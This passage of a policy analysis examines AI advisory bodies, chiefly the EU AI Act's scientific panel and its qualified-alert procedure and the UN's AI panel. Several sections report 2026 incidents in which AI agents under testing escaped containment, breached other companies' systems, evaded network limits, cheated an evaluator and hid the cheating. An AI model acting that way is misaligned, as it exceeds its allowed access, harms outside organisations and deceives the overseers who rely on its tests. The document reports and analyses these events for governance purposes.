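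Such rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people, since many leading researchers work for the companies or own shares in them. They might also reassure the public less than their supporters hope. Kennedy cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed ACIP's members, but the share of members declaring one had already fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, as Pham-Kanter (now publishing as Kanter) and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. Strict rules remove a good reason to dismiss a committee, but an official who wants different advice can still dismiss it.

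### Making advisers harder to dismiss

Members need protection from dismissal even when their committee exists by statute, like the one on reactor safeguards. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of duty and require whoever dismisses a member to publish the reasons. It could have a body such as the National Academies draw up the list of candidates. It could also set a minimum number of members and meetings, which the law on the biosecurity board does not do.

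The Constitution may prevent Congress from giving a committee binding powers while also protecting its members from dismissal. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a different health panel, whose recommendations insurers must also follow, largely because the health secretary could dismiss the members at will and block their recommendations. If an AI committee had both binding powers and protection from dismissal, a company could argue that its members were powerful officials whom the president had to appoint with the Senate's consent. A committee that only gave advice would be less vulnerable to this challenge.

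However, courts have less to review when advice has no legal consequences. The doctors could challenge ACIP's new votes because those votes affected insurance and legal liability. Nobody had a similar claim when the AI Safety and Security Board disappeared. As a middle course, the law could require the regulator to get the committee's advice before approving a dangerous model, but leave the regulator free to reject that advice. A company or member of the public harmed by the decision could then ask a court whether a lawful committee had given the advice.

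Congress would also have to decide what happens if the committee has too few members to meet. When this happened with the vaccine committee, the older recommendations stayed in force, which kept children covered but delayed new products. For AI, the law could transfer the review to a named group of government scientists after 60 days, so that an administration could not block models or let them through unreviewed by leaving seats empty.

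The main objection to this is that voters elect a president partly to change policy, and a new government should not have to take advice only from people its opponents chose. Kennedy's version of this argument was stronger than his critics sometimes admit, because the Biden administration had appointed all 17 ACIP members, 13 of them in 2024. The health department said that without dismissals Trump could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

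Better timing of appointments would address much of that complaint. An AI committee could have 16 members serving four-year terms, with four terms ending each summer. A new president would then choose four members in the first year, half the committee by the second, and a majority by the third. The law could also bar an outgoing administration from filling seats before they became vacant.

In the meantime, the president would still control policy, because the Commerce Secretary could allow a model's release against the committee's advice after publishing the committee's warning and the reasons for rejecting it.

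## The expert panels on AI of the European Union and the United Nations

The AI committees that American administrations have dismissed or left idle could only give advice. The EU's scientific panel on AI can also send the European Commission a formal warning about a model if a majority of its members vote to do so, and Commission officials then have two weeks to decide whether to act on it. The United Nations' panel of AI experts assesses evidence for governments but cannot start an inquiry. In autumn 2026 both panels worked on the problem of AI models that had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

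### How the Commission chose its experts

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts, the maximum, on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

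The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the selection rules. If enough qualified people apply, the panel should include one to three nationals from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The European Commission lists 11 members from other countries, including Canada, the United States and China. Most members work at universities.

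During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests, including relevant interests of close relatives. But the regulation sets no waiting period for people who have recently left a company, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. Former employees are useful because they know how a laboratory runs its tests. The regulation also lets members join an AI company as soon as they leave the panel, so it does not prevent later rewards like those that many of the Food and Drug Administration's advisers received from drug companies.

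EU panel members have more protection from dismissal than American advisers do. The Commission can remove a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general power to dismiss people whose advice it dislikes. However, all 60 terms began together, so the Commission could replace the whole panel when they end in June 2028.

In the meantime, the Commission can influence the panel in less visible ways. Its staff run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Members receive pay only for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested. They may investigate a model on their own initiative, but they would receive only expenses for that work.

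### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. The grounds for one appear in the European Commission's *Article 90*, part of its online guide to the Act, and the regulation sets out the procedure:

1. Members need a reason to suspect one of two things. Either a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or it meets the Act's definition of a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this definition if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.
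2. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for the alert. The rule requires a majority of the whole panel, so a member who misses the vote has the same effect as one who votes against.
3. The alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give reasons. Members can add information that they have gathered themselves.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until it has received it.
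5. The AI Office then either closes the alert or begins an inquiry, after informing a board of representatives from the EU's member states. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

The required level of proof is low, which suits a panel whose members will rarely have seen the model's test results. The AI Office's decision is the weak point, because the regulation does not require officials to give reasons for closing an alert. The panel's opinions and recommendations must be made public, with any secrets removed, but the regulation does not say whether that includes alerts. A public alert from 31 respected scientists would be hard to ignore, but the AI Office could close a confidential one without anyone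 outside knowing. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep its advisers' letter about the Fermi reactor to itself in much the same way.

The alert has also lost some of its original purpose. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission did not get its full powers to enforce them until August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year in between. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten of those twelve months had passed.

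The Commission can now open an inquiry without waiting for an alert. An alert would still force officials to decide by a certain date, which could matter if they were short of staff or worried about a dispute with the US government over American companies.

### Asking to see a company's documents

A third of the panel, or 20 members, can authorise a request for a company's documents. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, makes the request and must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and has two weeks to decide. It can refuse, but it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company.

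Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, usually two, may read what the company sends. Their access is temporary, and the AI Office can withhold the documents from them if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect companies from leaks, but they can make it hard to win enough votes for an alert. If three members had read the documents and found them alarming, at least 28 others would have to vote for an alert without seeing the evidence. The three could describe their concerns only in general terms, unless the AI Office let them share more. Some members might reasonably refuse to accuse a company on that basis.

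The Commission also appoints the rapporteurs, so members who started an investigation themselves might not include anyone entitled to make a request. As one safeguard, the AI Office must regularly tell the member states' board which requests it has received and how it decided them. The 27 governments would therefore learn of a pattern of refusals, though the public might not.

Even with these obstacles, the panel has a better route to a company's internal documents than the American homeland security board had.

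### The incidents behind the October meeting

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. The models were working as agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September study by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, places the activity between May and July, during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

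Hugging Face said in a blog post, quoted by Scientific American, that the intruder had accessed "several credentials" and a small set of internal data. The company had found no sign of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

Two other companies reported similar failures. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model taking a cybersecurity test had got into three companies' real systems, using details it found on the internet and logins it guessed (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

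All of this happened inside the companies' own testing programmes, where a passive shareholder or an outside adviser is least likely to notice a problem. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026). The article argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one for future incidents. Herbosch is also on the Commission's list of panel members.

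### How the Commission and its panel responded

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Members discussed the incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. The same day, Virkkunen said publicly that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

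Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

The panel helped write some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

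The panel was able to do this useful work without a formal vote only because the AI Office wanted its help. The panel's formal powers are for occasions when officials do not want to act, and nobody has tested them yet. The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert, and the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions none.

By early December the Commission was close to opening formal proceedings, a more serious step. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that they could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

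A legal dispute could limit both the inquiry and the panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If that argument fails, the panel could still vote for an alert about an unreleased model, but the Commission might have no power to act on it. The outcome of this dispute will probably affect the panel's usefulness more than whether an alert needs 31 votes or 20.

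The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel. The forum advises on the whole AI Act, including technical standards, and its members come from industry, civil society and universities (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). In November it elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. Keeping companies in a separate forum lets officials hear from them without giving their employees a vote on whether to issue an alert.

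### A UN panel that may not recommend policies

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported that the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though two of its members are American professors.

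More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN panel's 40 places. Members serve for three years and do not represent their governments or employers. Unlike the EU's panel, the UN panel can include people from companies. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington said its members come from "academia, the private sector, civil society, government, and international organizations".

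In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned mainly that safeguards could not keep pace with the growth in AI's abilities. Nobody had a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, and evidence of agents violating their instructions was growing. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they make rules, but that it may arrive too late to help. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

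The UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It also has to leave out military uses of AI. The panel can tell governments that licensing is one way to control a dangerous industry, but it cannot advise them to license AI companies. There is a good reason for this restriction, since governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same account of the risks. The United States objected to the panel despite the restriction, before the panel had written anything.

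This approach showed its limits in September, when the panel published its study of the Hugging Face incident. The study reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but recommended none of them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days later one of the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Council that frontier AI needed licensing. Members can therefore argue individually for policies that they cannot recommend together, though many listeners will not distinguish a member's view from the panel's.

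A panel can also influence policy through its choice of subject. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the September study treated the break-in mainly as a problem with the model's goals. They argued that OpenAI had given its agents a fixed target and weak restrictions, and that the obvious remedy was to hold the company liable. They also disliked the study's human-like descriptions of the agents, such as saying that they made a "sacrifice" for their group.

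That criticism is partly fair. A government that sees the incident as a scientific puzzle will fund research, whereas one that sees it as negligence will change the law on damages. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did discuss liability, and its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identified the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel worried more that training could produce agents that hide what they are doing. Better security around a test would help with that only as long as the agents could not defeat it.

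### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

Supporters of a UN panel on AI often took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Since 1988 the IPCC has brought scientists together to assess climate research, and like the UN AI panel, it avoids prescribing policy. The main difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while no government approves the AI panel's text. The AI panel's members need only broad agreement among themselves, and none has to endorse every point.

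Line-by-line approval makes it difficult for a government to reject the findings later, because its officials accepted the wording. It also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014, for example, they cut charts of emissions by country income group from an IPCC summary. If the UN AI panel had worked this way, the United States could have spent weeks contesting each sentence about American companies. The panel avoided that, but the United States can reject the findings more easily because it never approved the wording.

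The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, is a separate project that grew out of a summit Britain hosted in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on it, but the independent experts who wrote it had the final say. Like the UN panel, they assessed evidence and did not recommend particular policies.

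| | Who approves the text | How long it takes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (alerts) | A majority of its members | No fixed time to prepare; two weeks for a reply | The AI Office must act or close the alert |
| UN AI panel | Its members, by broad consensus | Under five months for the preliminary report; yearly reports after that | Governments discuss it at a UN meeting |
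| International AI Safety Report | The experts who write it | About a year between editions | No government has to respond |
| IPCC | Governments, line by line for summaries | About eight years for the latest full cycle, 2015 to 2023 | Countries use it in climate negotiations |

Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, so he has a role in all three AI bodies in the table. This helps them share knowledge quickly. But if all three give the same warning, governments should not count it as three independent opinions.

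### Do scientific assessments change policy?

The IPCC has the longest record. It published its first assessment in 1990, and countries agreed a climate convention two years later. In 2018 it reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about mid-century. The following year Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement, on the advice of a statutory committee that had drawn on the report.

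It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, because public concern about the climate was rising at the same time. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60% since 1990, so the IPCC seems to have influenced governments' promises much more than their actions.

Scientific assessments have worked better where a law or treaty required someone to respond. British ministers have to respond in Parliament to their climate committee's yearly progress reports. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires its members to review those controls against current science at least every four years. Members tightened the controls several times in the 1990s, and production of the worst chemicals almost stopped. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, since few companies made the chemicals and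 substitutes were available. Similarly, only a few companies make frontier AI models, but they have no harmless substitute to sell.

The EU's qualified alert follows the same principle, because officials who receive one must make a decision. The UN panel presents its yearly reports to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments not to wait, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. No government had to explain afterwards what it had done about the findings.

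There is little evidence yet about the AI panels' own effect. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic soon after the scientific panel's special meeting, but the companies' disclosures had already made headlines around the world. Officials would probably have questioned them even without the panel, though the panel improved the questions.

### Can part-time experts keep up with AI?

An eight-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. In its preliminary report, the UN panel cited a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long in the year between two reports. A yearly report can still explain how risks arise, but its account of what models can do will soon be out of date.

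The UN panel has tried to solve this with shorter studies. It published its analysis of the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which is fast for a committee of 40 people from every region. The EU's panel did not hold its special meeting until October. The two-week deadline for answering an alert is reasonable, but it helps little if the panel takes three months to agree on an alert.

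Access is a harder problem than speed. Neither panel can examine an unreleased model whenever it wants to. The UN panel based its September study on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, other research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The panel has no power to demand anything from a company. If the two companies had not disclosed the incident, the panel would probably have been unable to study it.

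The Commission may appoint individual members of the EU's panel to test a model on its behalf, so an expert could check a company's claims rather than just read them. But the Commission decides when to order a test, and the research exemption may put models outside its reach until a company releases them. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for computing power and test results.

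Members of both panels also have other jobs. The EU's panel held two regular meetings and one special meeting in its first six months and met in person for the first time on 23 November. Its members were still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyber risks and biological weapons. Part-time members keep their research skills and do not depend on the Commission for their income, which helps them stay independent. But they cannot follow several companies' new models from week to week.

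Full-time technical staff could do that and bring the most worrying cases to the members. The EU panel's secretariat comes from the AI Office and the Commission's research service, so its resources depend on theirs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Staff who answered to the panel's chair could more easily investigate a company that the AI Office preferred to leave alone.

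### Who could weaken or end the panels

The Commission cannot abolish its scientific panel on its own, because the AI Act provides for the panel and its right to issue alerts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to change the Act. The Commission has more control over the panel's daily work through appointments, pay and the secretariat. It owns no shares in the companies that the panel examines, so it does not have the financial conflict of interest that the US government would have if it took half of OpenAI. But the Commission wants Europe to attract AI investment, and it has to deal with an American government that dislikes foreign regulation of American companies.

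The UN panel is more independent of its parent body than the EU panel is. The UN provides a secretariat, but its staff do not direct the scientific work, and the panel does not need the UN's approval for its findings. Donors pay at least part of the cost, so the panel could shrink if they gave less, even without a vote to close it. The current members' terms run until February 2029, and their first full report is due in 2027.
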